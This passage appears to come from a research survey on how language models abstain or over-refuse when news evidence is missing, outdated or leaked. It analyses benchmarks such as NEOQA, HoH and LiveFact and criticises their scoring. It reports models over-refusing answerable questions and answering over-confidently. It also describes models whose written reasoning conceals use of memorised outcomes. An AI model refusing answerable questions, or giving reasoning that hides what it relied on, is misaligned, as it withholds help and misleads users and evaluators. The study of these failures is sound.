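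Every model did best with no irrelevant articles. Scores fell mostly with the first 20 and were fairly stable after that. Phi-3 mini and Qwen2.5 7B declined most, and the two larger Qwen2.5 models did best. Qwen2.5 14B mostly abstained when a fact was missing and there were no irrelevant articles, but with 80 irrelevant articles it often answered as if the bridge fact were there. In the trial runs used to choose its instructions, which had no irrelevant articles, it abstained on 83.9% of multi-hop questions with missing evidence, compared with 44.9% in the main test. The trial runs used different stories, so that gap is only a rough guide.

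Extra articles could make a model do worse because it overlooks a needed fact, or because it finds both facts but fails to combine them. Zhang, Meng and Collier tried to separate these failures in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They used 402 answerable *NEOQA* items, each with the two needed articles and 16 others. In some runs, they added a sentence identifying the two articles that contained the answer. This should have helped if the model had simply overlooked an article.

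The hint helped a little, raising accuracy on *NEOQA* by between 0.5 and 6.4 percentage points across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one of them tested with and without extended reasoning. The gains were mostly larger on MuSiQue, a dataset based on Wikipedia, where they reached 12 points. Zhang and his co-authors conclude that overlooked evidence is the main bottleneck in general.

 

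On *NEOQA* itself, the evidence for that conclusion is weaker. Qwen2.5 7B averaged about 52% without the hint and 54% with it, but 69% when it had only the two needed articles. The hint therefore recovered about 2 of the 17 points that the model lost to the other articles. When those 16 other articles came from unrelated stories, the model averaged about 60%, so their subject matters too. Even with only the two needed articles, the best model reached 71.6%, failing on more than a quarter of the questions.

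The main comparison did not test whether models abstain when a fact is missing, because both needed articles were always present. "Unanswerable" was therefore always wrong, but the results do not show how many of the failures were over-refusals. A side check removed all the articles, which makes abstaining easier than when only some of the evidence is missing. Four of the six model configurations then chose "Unanswerable" every time, another did so 94% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 61% of the time.

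### Step-by-step reasoning

Glockner and colleagues repeated the main experiment with instructions to reason step by step before answering, which could help because a model that writes out "the author of the exposé is" has to fill in a name. The ADTScore rose for all four Phi-3 models and fell for all three Qwen2.5 models, though the change for Qwen2.5 7B was negligible.

Phi-3 mini changed most, from 12.9 to 41.9. Its abstention rate on multi-hop questions with a missing fact rose from 3.1% to 42.7%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 79.8% to 53.8%. Qwen2.5 32B, by contrast, answered slightly more of the answerable multi-hop questions correctly (82.7% instead of 79.4%) but abstained less on every type of unanswerable question, with uncertain specificity down from 26.7% to 19.4%. For that model, reasoning seems mainly to have replaced errors on answerable questions with errors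 on unanswerable ones.

These models reasoned at length only because the instructions told them to. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, has a built-in thinking mode. In that mode it did about as well with 16 extra articles as with none, but it wrote about six times as much text to do so. All of those questions were answerable, so the result does not show whether the extra reasoning would help it abstain.

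### Newer models

The models in the main experiment and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not measure what current systems can do. There appear to be no published abstention scores on *NEOQA* for models released in 2026. Researchers still use the dataset. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), for instance, gives the dataset's fictional people, places and organisations alternative attributes, such as a different eye colour or industry, to study how models handle conflicting sources rather than missing evidence.

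Newer models are much better at following a chain of facts. On the 73 rebuilt questions with rival chains, Tao and colleagues found that six earlier models, including GPT-4o, averaged 19.5% with all the evidence present, while the three models from 2026 averaged 82.8%. A model that can distinguish the son's manuscript from the nephew's may also be better at noticing that no article identifies the son. The experiment does not settle this, because it measured only whether models still gave the right answer after a deletion. A model that abstained would have scored the same as one that confidently named the nephew's manuscript.

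## How the right answer changes with the date of the evidence

Glockner and colleagues changed the right answer by removing articles. With real news, the right answer changes as new articles come out, so test makers and models both have to keep track of four dates that are easy to confuse.

### Event, report, question and training data

Suppose that a mayor resigns on Monday evening (the event date) and a newspaper reports it on Wednesday (the report date). On Tuesday (the question date), someone asks a language model whether the mayor has resigned. The model's training data ends in the previous year (the knowledge cut-off). The right answer on Tuesday is "Unanswerable", because no article available by then reports the resignation, but it changes to "Yes" on Wednesday once the newspaper has reported it.

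If test makers set the label by the event date, they will expect "Yes" even when no article available to the model reports the event, and they will record an over-refusal when the model abstains. They may also wrongly assume that an article's publication date is the day the answer first became known. Newspapers report some events late, and another paper may have had the story earlier. The test would then penalise a model for answering correctly from the earlier article. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, where they generated forecasting questions from news articles. For their test set, they had a model with a search tool look for the earliest date on which each question could be answered. They then dropped the questions that could be answered before the test period, which left 64%.

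Models can confuse the date an article was published with the date a question asks about. An article from last spring that names the mayor supports an answer about last spring, but someone else may hold the office now. A model that treats the article as current is answering over-confidently. It over-refuses if it dismisses an old article about something that does not change, such as the mayor's birthplace.

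When a question names a period, like the one about Anna Karina's spouse from 1966 to 1967, that period determines which events matter, whatever the question date. Passages about other periods can make a model less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the parts of a text that concerned the period in the question, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 40.0% to 45.2% on the easier half of the TimeQA dataset, and from 30.0% to 34.1% on the harder half.

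A question without a date is a problem if its answer changes over time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training data in which the correct response is to abstain when a question about current statistics or policies lacks a clear date. Clearly dated historical questions keep their answers.

A model's training cut-off can also cause errors. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had training data up to September 2024, which cannot show what happened in 2026, so the denial was over-confident. But the cut-off may not be the whole explanation. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don't they?* points out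 that a fixed cut-off should produce outdated replies every time, but researchers at the Tow Center did not observe this.

A model can also reject good evidence because the evidence is newer than its training data. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, gave Google's Gemini 3 real headlines from 2025, but the model had no training data from that year and did not accept that it was 2025. It accepted the headlines after Karpathy turned on its search tool, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

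### RealTime QA: new questions every week

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) kept the question date and the search date the same by asking about each week's news that week. From June 2022, it posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from news quizzes by CNN, *The Week* and *USA Today*, and immediately ran a Google search for each one.

OpenAI's GPT-3 got 66.5% of the first year's 1,470 questions right when given articles from the Google search. It got 43.9% right with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which was no better than the 44.9% it got with no articles. The researchers, using Google, correctly answered 96.7% of a sample of 300 questions.

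In a second setting, a program replaced one option at random with "none of the above". GPT-3's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.4% with the Google articles, and from 44.9% to 34.1% without articles. This option resembles "Unanswerable", but it asserts that every listed answer is wrong, and a model needs evidence to establish that. If the articles leave the matter open, "none of the above" is as much a guess as the other options. The drop therefore shows that GPT-3 had trouble rejecting all the listed answers, and does not measure abstention.

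When the search did not return enough information, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated answer. Kasai and colleagues checked the answers it wrote in the first six weeks without being given answer options, and found 52% correct. In 34% of cases the search had failed to find the evidence, and in 13% GPT-3 had misread it. Abstaining would have been better when the evidence was insufficient, but the test did not allow it. Kasai and colleagues left for later research whether a system could recognise such cases and tell the user or search again.

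Adding dates to both the articles and the question raised GPT-3's accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%, but lowered it from 61.5% to 59.8% when "none of the above" was an option. The test covered only six weeks, or about 180 questions, so both changes could be chance. Without articles, adding the question date lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7%, perhaps because such recent dates were rare in GPT-3's training data.

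### HoH: outdated documents beside current ones

A search often returns old and new reports together. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the old ones matter. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a small model to pick out the edits that changed a fact. For example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook listed him with the Los Angeles Clippers in July and the Denver Nuggets in August. A language model then wrote a question for each change, with both the current and the outdated answer. The dataset has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents.

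Ouyang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 10,000 of the questions. They gave the models the current date and the date of each document, and instructed them to prefer the latest information. In the comparison below, the models always received the passage with the current answer and one other passage that was either outdated or related but unhelpful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct, with unhelpful passage | Correct, with outdated passage | No answer, with unhelpful passage | No answer, with outdated passage | Wrong, with unhelpful passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
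|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2 | 83.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 68.1 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8 | 55.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 |

One outdated passage made every model give more wrong answers and refuse to answer more often, even though the evidence was always sufficient. Further unhelpful passages did much less harm. With six of them, Llama 3.1 70B still got 92.6% of questions right.

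The order of the passages affected accuracy, though it should not matter to a model that uses their dates. Llama 3.1 70B got 90.1% right with the newest passage first and 75.1% with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5 7B got 42.1% with the newest first and 70.0% with the oldest first. The two models apparently favoured opposite ends of the list.

The models were most likely to answer over-confidently when the search found only an outdated passage, whose answer they often repeated. They admitted not knowing more often when the search found neither the outdated nor the current version. The case with only an outdated passage is awkward to label in a test of abstention. *HoH* counts "Clippers" as a harmful answer, although a reader who has only the July article has no sign that Westbrook has moved. Under a strict standard, the article establishes his team in July but not in August. That standard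 would make nearly every present-tense question unanswerable, because no article is fully up to date. A sensible cut-off for an article's age depends on how quickly the fact tends to change, which a model has to judge from general knowledge.

Giving newer documents more weight in the search only partly helps. It cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current document from 87% to 70%, so the model more often lacks the evidence it needs.

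### LiveFact: one claim, three cut-offs

RealTime QA and *HoH* each have one correct answer per question at any given time. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) change the correct label of a claim as evidence arrives. They collected 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025 and 25,064 pieces of evidence about them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about the events, roughly a third of them true, a third false and a third impossible to verify.

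Each claim has three evidence sets, with cut-offs three days before the date of the news headline, on that date, and three days after it. Each set contains whatever was published up to its cut-off. The model chooses "Real", "Fake" or "Ambiguous", and Xu and colleagues score the choice in two ways. In Classification Mode, the correct label is the claim's final status, whatever the cut-off. In Inference Mode, the only one that tests abstention, the correct label is "Ambiguous" if human reviewers decided that the evidence at that cut-off was not enough for a judgement.

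One event in the dataset concerns three Chinese astronauts stranded on their space station. The true claim is that debris had damaged their return capsule and that China would launch a replacement on 25 November. If headlines from three days earlier did not mention the damage or the launch, the claim's label at that cut-off would be "Ambiguous", and it would change to "Real" once later headlines reported them. A false claim's label changes from "Ambiguous" to "Fake" in the same way. Claims written to be unverifiable stay "Ambiguous", such as the claim that China delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit prime-time television. Later headlines are unlikely to settle whether that was the motive.

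The label counts in Inference Mode show how the claims moved:

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline date | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after the headline date | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Nearly all the change comes on or before the headline date, when 2,100 claims get a definite label. Another 109 get one in the next three days. At the first cut-off, 3,698 claims are "Ambiguous". o4-mini wrote 1,473 of these to be unverifiable, so they will stay open, and later evidence could settle the other 2,225 or so. By the last cut-off, only about 16 of those are still unsettled.

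The evidence could settle 694 claims three days before the headline, presumably because some of the facts in those claims were already public. The headline date is the date of the report, and many stories run for days.

For copyright reasons, the dataset keeps only the title, source and publication time of each article, so models have little more than headlines to judge claims by. A headline can establish that China plans a launch, but the details that would confirm or refute a claim are often in the body of the article.

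### Would always saying "Ambiguous" win?

At the earliest cut-off, a program that always answered "Ambiguous" would be right on 3,698 of 4,392 claims, or 84.2%. None of the 18 models in the main results did that well, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 82.8%. On claims from December 2025, the program would also beat all eight models tested, with 83.7% against 82.8% for the best of them.

Xu and colleagues recognise the problem and also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels with equal weight. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it uses the label) and recall (the share of claims with that label that it finds). The constant program has a precision of 0.842 and a recall of 1 for "Ambiguous", which gives an F1 of 0.914. Its F1 for "Real" and "Fake" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.914 / 3, or about 30 on a scale of 100.

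But they base their label "uncertainty aware" on a different measure, the "reasoning gap", which is accuracy in Inference Mode minus accuracy in Classification Mode at the earliest cut-off. The table gives this gap for five models and for the constant program, whose figures follow from the label counts. The accuracy columns show Inference Mode.

| | Accuracy, 3 days before | Accuracy, headline date | Accuracy, 3 days after | Macro-F1, 3 days before | Reasoning gap |
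|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Ambiguous" | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 30.5 | +50.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 71.5 | 71.9 | 60.9 | +37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 64.2 | +33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 60.3 | +38.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 54.5 | +14.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 33.5 | −21.2 |

The constant program has a larger gap than any model because the measure does not penalize over-refusal. In the paper's formula, a model's verdict depends on the claim, the evidence and some background, and the mode affects only the label that the verdict is compared with. The labels differ between modes only for the 2,225 claims that the evidence does not yet settle. If a model labels A of these claims "Ambiguous" and already gives C of them their final label, its gap is (A − C) / 4,392. Abstaining on claims that the evidence does settle leaves the gap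 unchanged, so a model that always abstains gets the highest possible gap.

Xu and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B, which has a gap of 38 points, as an example of an uncertainty-aware model. Its macro-F1 at the earliest cut-off is the third highest of the 18, so it does not simply abstain on everything. But a model that can tell when evidence is missing should also be able to tell when it is present, and Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on half of the claims from the headline date on. The published scores do not show how many of those errors were over-refusals and how many were confusions between "Real" and "Fake". GPT-5.2 was about as accurate at the earliest cut-off and far more accurate later, so the description seems to fit it better.

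The opposite description, "overconfident", has better support. Llama-3.3-70B made about 3,350 errors at the earliest cut-off, and at most 694 of them were on claims with a definite label. So it gave a definite verdict on at least 2,650 (about 72%) of the 3,698 claims that the evidence left open.

The paper's overall ranking has a related weakness. Qwen3-235B ranks first with an average of 72.4, against 71.5 for GPT-5.2, but half of the twelve scores behind each average come from Classification Mode. Xu and colleagues point out that, at the earliest cut-off, this mode rewards models for guessing how a story will turn out. On the six Inference Mode scores alone, GPT-5.2 averages 76.0 and Qwen3-235B averages 74.0.

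### GPT-5.2 on false claims

Xu and colleagues also broke down GPT-5.2's verdicts on the 1,390 claims labelled "Fake" at the headline date:

| GPT-5.2's output | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake" (correct) | 1,157 | 83.24% |
| "Ambiguous" | 147 | 10.58% |
| No output | 83 | 5.97% |
| "Real" | 3 | 0.22% |

The model almost never endorsed a false claim. Xu and colleagues attribute the empty outputs to safety filters reacting to war and politics, which would make them refusals rather than abstentions. They conclude that leading models now err mainly by being too cautious.

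The breakdown is too narrow to support that conclusion. It includes only claims that the evidence supposedly refutes, so over-confident answering, which requires insufficient evidence, could not appear in it. GPT-5.2 made about 1,040 errors at the headline date, and only 233 of them are in this table. The other 800 or so concern true or unverifiable claims, and the paper does not report how many of those were definite verdicts on claims that the evidence left open.

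Some of the 147 "Ambiguous" verdicts may also be right. To write false claims, o4-mini was told to contradict the evidence or fabricate details beyond it, and the evidence does not necessarily refute a fabricated detail. The example that Xu and colleagues discuss is a claim that a senior US diplomat privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 replied that the coverage did not clearly corroborate this. Xu and colleagues call the reply over-cautious on the grounds that the evidence contradicts the claim, but headlines can rarely rule out a private demand. Under FEVER's rules, a claim like this would probably be labelled "NotEnoughInfo".

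The distinction between "Fake" and "Ambiguous" is unclear in other cases too. The false claim about the astronauts cites a leaked bulletin according to which they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. Someone reading the headlines would struggle to refute this as much as the claim about prime-time television, yet the first is labeled "Fake" and the second "Ambiguous". All the reviewers were authors of the paper, so nobody independent checked the labels in such cases.

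### How later information gets into earlier evidence

All of this depends on evidence sets that contain nothing from after the cut-off. To test a model on a past date, researchers often restrict a search engine to pages from before that date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set each question's opening date as the search limit and used a language model to look for later information in about 39,000 pages from Google and 34,000 from DuckDuckGo.

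At least one page contained a major leak for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% and 55%, respectively. The language model's ratings exactly matched human reviewers' ratings on 76% of 134 sampled pages, so these percentages are approximate, but leaks are clearly common.

Some pages contained information from after their listed dates. Website owners edit old pages, so a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained nothing new itself, but a box of related stories beside it reported a missile launch in December 2023. Other pages carry wrong dates, such as one that gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

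The absence of a reported event can also leak the answer. For a question from 2021 on whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 with no war in it. A model can infer the answer from this timeline because it is full and dates from after the period in question, whereas missing reports prove little in the bridge example.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by having the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. The model scored 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.244 without any pages, so the clean pages hardly helped.

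In a test of abstention, a leak makes the label wrong. The test makers mark a question "Unanswerable" as of its date, but the model reads a later page that answers it. A correct answer then counts as over-confident, although the evidence was sufficient, and the model gets credit for abstaining if it overlooks the page.

Search results can reveal later events even when the pages are old and unedited, because the search engine ranks them using present-day knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages on US politics, an association that arose from the events of January 2021. Removing pages that contain later facts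 would not solve this problem, since the pages returned may all predate the cutoff.

### Fixed archives and what they leave open

Chandak and colleagues used the Common Crawl News archive instead of live search. The archive stores monthly copies of news articles as they were at the time, so later edits do not affect them. Their collection had about a million articles from 60 sources. As a further precaution, they gave the model only articles published at least a month before the question was settled. Even so, the articles raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models tested.

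An archive has gaps, however. Reuters and the Associated Press, among others, do not allow Common Crawl to copy their articles, so a question may be unanswerable from the archive even though anyone could have found the answer in a newspaper that day. Labeling such a question unanswerable is acceptable if the label depends on the evidence set, but not if it depends on what was public knowledge. The ranking problem can also return if the program that selects articles from the archive is newer than the question. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older ranking model or simple word matching, though either makes the results somewhat worse.

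An archive also cannot remove what a model learned in training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what was known before 2023 and asked them about later events. Some of these events came before the end of the models' training data and some after it. Without the instruction, the models forecast the earlier events much better than the later ones, which is consistent with remembering the outcomes. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from after 2022, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

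Harder questions do not seem to explain the remaining difference. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, had a score of 0.204. On events after both models' training data ended, their scores were nearly equal.

Testing a model on events after its release is safest, because developers' stated cut-offs are only approximate. Qwen3's developers state no cut-off, and the models give different dates when asked, so Chandak and colleagues tested the models only on events after their release in April 2025. *LiveFact* takes a similar approach with monthly updates. Its first events date from November 2025, three months after GPT-5.2's stated cut-off.

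Xu and colleagues also made a version of *LiveFact* with invented names, to detect models that have memorised the claims. With invented names, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 64.6% to 81.6% at the earliest cut-off but fell from 74.6% to 69.1% at the headline date. The model was probably more likely to answer "Ambiguous" when the people and places were unfamiliar, although the evidence was otherwise the same.

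## How the option to abstain is worded and how an abstention is recognised

A model's abstention rate depends on how the test lets it abstain, as well as on the evidence. Tests use four main formats:

| Format | What it reveals to the model | Error it tends to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| "Unanswerable" listed on every item | Some questions may have no answer, but not which ones | Over-refusal, mainly when there are only two other options |
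| "None of the above" listed | The right answer may be missing from the list | Over-confident answering |
| An instruction to say when the evidence is insufficient | Abstaining is allowed, often with the exact words to use | Over-refusal |
| Free text with no invitation to abstain | Nothing | Over-confident answering |

These are only tendencies, as the models in *NEOQA* still answered most of the multi-hop questions that lacked a needed fact, even though every item offered "Unanswerable" as an option. Answerable items need the option too, because otherwise its presence would give away the right choice. Free-text questions that don't mention abstaining are probably closest to how people ask chatbots about the news.

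### Inviting a model to abstain

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had three models answer questions about a passage in free text, with and without an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, the instruction raised Flan-T5's F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions from 5.7 to 85.6. Without it, the model recognised only about 3% of them. Across the three models and three datasets, the instruction raised F1 by 37 to 80 points.

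Inviting the models to abstain also lowered scores on answerable questions by 8.3% on average, presumably because the models abstained on some of them. The drop is small compared with the gains, but these models are several generations old, and the figures may not apply to current ones.

Even when the prompt did not invite the models to abstain, a simple classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the models' internal activity at the first word of a reply. Its F1 was at least 75 for every model and dataset. So the models often answered even though their internal activity contained information that could have led them to abstain.

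The wording of the invitation to abstain also mattered. Slobodkin and his co-authors tried three versions, which told the model to reply: "unanswerable" if the passage did not answer the question, "IDK" if the model did not know the answer, or "N/A" if there was no correct answer. "IDK" gave the lowest overall accuracy for every model on every dataset. With Flan-T5 on SQuAD 2.0, 60.5% of replies were exactly right with "IDK" and 85.0% with "unanswerable". The first condition concerns the passage, the second the model's knowledge and the third the question itself. Only the first fits a test of sufficient evidence, since a model may know an answer that the passage does not contain.

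### The standard of proof in *NEOQA*

Glockner and colleagues adapted that version for the shortest of their five prompts, which contains little more than the rule about answering "with certainty". The other four also instruct the model to compare the question with the articles and check that the articles together confirm every detail needed. Three of these also require the answer "Unanswerable" when the question contradicts the articles. In the most demanding prompt, the model must also write down how it verified each detail.

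The phrase "with certainty" in *NEOQA*'s instruction sets how sure a model must be before it answers. Suppose that the article identifying Selvia Renek as the exposé's author is missing, and a model estimates a 90% chance that the blogger who criticised the certification programme also wrote the exposé. The model should give the blogger's view if it is told to pick the most likely answer, but it should abstain under *NEOQA*'s instruction. Without a stated standard, it would be hard to call either choice an error.

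The prompts set slightly different standards. Three allow the model to assume that an article reports events from its publication date, unless the article indicates otherwise. The two shortest prompts omit this, so a model that reads them strictly could abstain on a time-span question that the test counts as answerable.

### Choosing the best prompt for each model

Glockner and colleagues gave each model the prompt with the highest ADTScore in their trial runs, which was always either the shortest or the one that requires written checks:

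| Model | ADTScore in trial, shortest prompt | ADTScore in trial, written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 16.9 | 52.0 |
| Phi-3 small | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| Phi-3 medium | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.5 | 66.7 |

The prompt changes how the models rank. With the shortest prompt, Qwen2.5 32B comes first and Phi-3 mini comes last by a wide margin. When each model gets its best prompt, Qwen2.5 14B comes first and Phi-3 mini comes fourth.

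Changing the prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. When the shortest prompt was replaced with the next one, Qwen2.5 32B's abstention rate on false-premise questions fell from 70.2% to 39.4%, but its accuracy on answerable time-span questions rose from 54.5% to 75.5%. The more detailed instructions made this model less cautious, although they were meant to make it check more.

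Choosing a prompt for each model is reasonable, because any single wording may suit some models better than others, and a developer would adjust the instructions to the model anyway. But the scores then compare combinations of model and prompt, so a small gap between two models may come from the prompts. In the main test, for example, Qwen2.5 32B scored 53.2 and Qwen2.5 14B scored 51.6, but they used different prompts.

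The prompt that performs best in a trial may also not perform best in the main test. Phi-3 mini scored 52.0 in a trial without irrelevant articles, but only 12.9 in the main test, which included dozens of them.

### When an extra option causes over-refusal

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an answer option to questions that all had an answer. On logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite labelled a conclusion true or false, the extra option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the puzzles. On exam questions with four options, adding "Unknown" as a fifth made little difference.

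The label on the abstain option had little effect. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One reply described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. However, the models picked "Unknown" far more often on puzzles where it was the right answer, so their use of the extra option depended on the puzzle.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered all along, but guessing alone would give 50%. If the models either solved a puzzle or guessed, they solved about a third of these puzzles and guessed the rest (0.32 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.66). The premises settled every puzzle, so all the abstentions were over-refusals, but on this estimate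 most happened because the models failed to work out the answer.

Adding "Unknown" also makes a true-or-false puzzle harder. Failing to prove the conclusion true is no longer a reason to choose "false", which now needs its own proof, as "No" does in the bridge example. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The extra option probably matters more for yes-or-no questions than for *NEOQA*, where "Unanswerable" is one of seven options.

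*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical exam questions with and without an option to abstain, and with and without key details. For most models, adding the option raised measured uncertainty much more than removing the details did, although GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. This suggests that models respond more to the format than to missing information. However, uncertainty was measured as the number of options that must be kept for the right answer to be among them at least 90% of the time. The option to abstain is itself a candidate for that set, so the longer list could explain part of the increase.

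### Why "None of the above" is a different claim

Choosing "None of the above", as in RealTime QA, requires evidence against every listed answer. For example, a question might ask on which day a bridge reopened and list 10, 11 and 12 March. If an article reports that it reopened on 13 March, the right choice is "None of the above". If the articles leave the date open, the right choice is "Unanswerable", and "None of the above" would be a guess. When the options are "Yes" and "No", "None of the above" can hardly ever be right, but "Unanswerable" often is.

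Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept to this distinction in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* when they adapted MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They used only questions with a single exact answer, since "None of the above" is valid only if such an answer exists but is not listed. Replacing the right answer with this option typically lowered the scores of 28 models by 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's score, for instance, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Replacing a wrong answer changed scores little, so the option's presence alone did not cause the drop.

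The drop varies a lot between models. *None of the Others* (2025) reports falls of 10 to 92.5% from a similar replacement, with some models doing worse than chance. The drop probably occurs because models compare the options with one another instead of checking each against the facts, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes in its title. Comparing options works in an ordinary exam, where one option is always right, but in a news test it would lead to over-confident answers, as when a model attributes Drentoff's worry about costs to the exposé's author because no other option fits better. Tam and colleagues found a much smaller drop in mathematics, perhaps because a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it is missing.

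Models also treat the two kinds of wording differently. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer to medical questions with one of three options. On difficult real cases with three wrong diagnoses listed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" more than 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Random choice among four options would give 25%. Across the 17 models tested, adding "I don't know" to the options increased the number of wrong answers.

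Guo and colleagues treat the three options as interchangeable ways to avoid a wrong diagnosis, and they attribute the differences to a lack of humility. But a model that works out the diagnosis and sees that it is not listed can truthfully choose "None of the above", while "I don't know" would be false. Choosing a wrong diagnosis is still an error, and GPT-5.2 did so in about three quarters of the cases that offered "I don't know". However, low use of "I don't know" is weak evidence about how a model handles missing information, because these cases lacked the correct answer option and not necessarily any information about the patient.

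### Recognising an abstention in free text

In a multiple-choice test, a program can read off the chosen option, which is one reason Glockner and colleagues used that format. Free text requires a judgement about whether a reply counts as an abstention. A fixed rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but it can miss wordings that its author did not foresee. Slobodkin and colleagues used a list of phrases that includes "I don't know", "Unanswerable" and "None of the above", so their count combines claims that mean different things. Human coders can interpret any wording, but they are slow and may disagree. A language model used as a judge is faster than human coders and can handle more wordings than a fixed rule. Kirichenko and colleagues instructed their judge model to also count pointing out a problem in the question as abstaining, so a reply that corrects a false premise qualifies.

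In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods on 100 questions about 245 Korean policy reports. The reports do not answer 10 of the questions. One system ran a single search and then wrote an answer. It was instructed to reply that "this cannot be confirmed in the retrieved material" if the passages did not contain the answer. The other system, MARO, used five AI agents to plan, search, select, write and check.

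A keyword rule sorted the replies into three groups. A reply with the phrase "cannot be confirmed" and fewer than 400 characters counted as a clean refusal, meaning an abstention with no substitute answer. A longer reply with that phrase, or one with certain other admissions of a gap, counted as a hedge, and everything else as an answer. These are the counts from the first of three runs, which had similar results:

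| System | Type of question | Clean refusals | Hedges | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | Unanswerable (10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single search | Answerable (90) | 18 | 0 | 72 |
| MARO | Unanswerable (10) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| MARO | Answerable (90) | 0 | 1 | 89 |

MARO abstained on 9 of the 10 unanswerable questions if hedges count as abstentions, and on none if they count as answers. Its hedges mostly admitted that information was missing and then supplied related information. If the question is about 2021, giving the 2020 figure and labelling it as such may be honest and useful. Presenting that figure as a likely answer is closer to over-confident answering, but the keyword rule cannot distinguish the two.

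Many of the 18 clean refusals on answerable questions may have been justified. In 8 of the 18 cases, the search had found at least one of the passages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and Khoeurn and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict instruction. But the search had found all the marked passages in only one case. Many of the questions combine facts from several passages, so the system may often have lacked enough evidence to answer. The marked passages are an imperfect guide to this, though, because other passages in the reports sometimes support the same answer.

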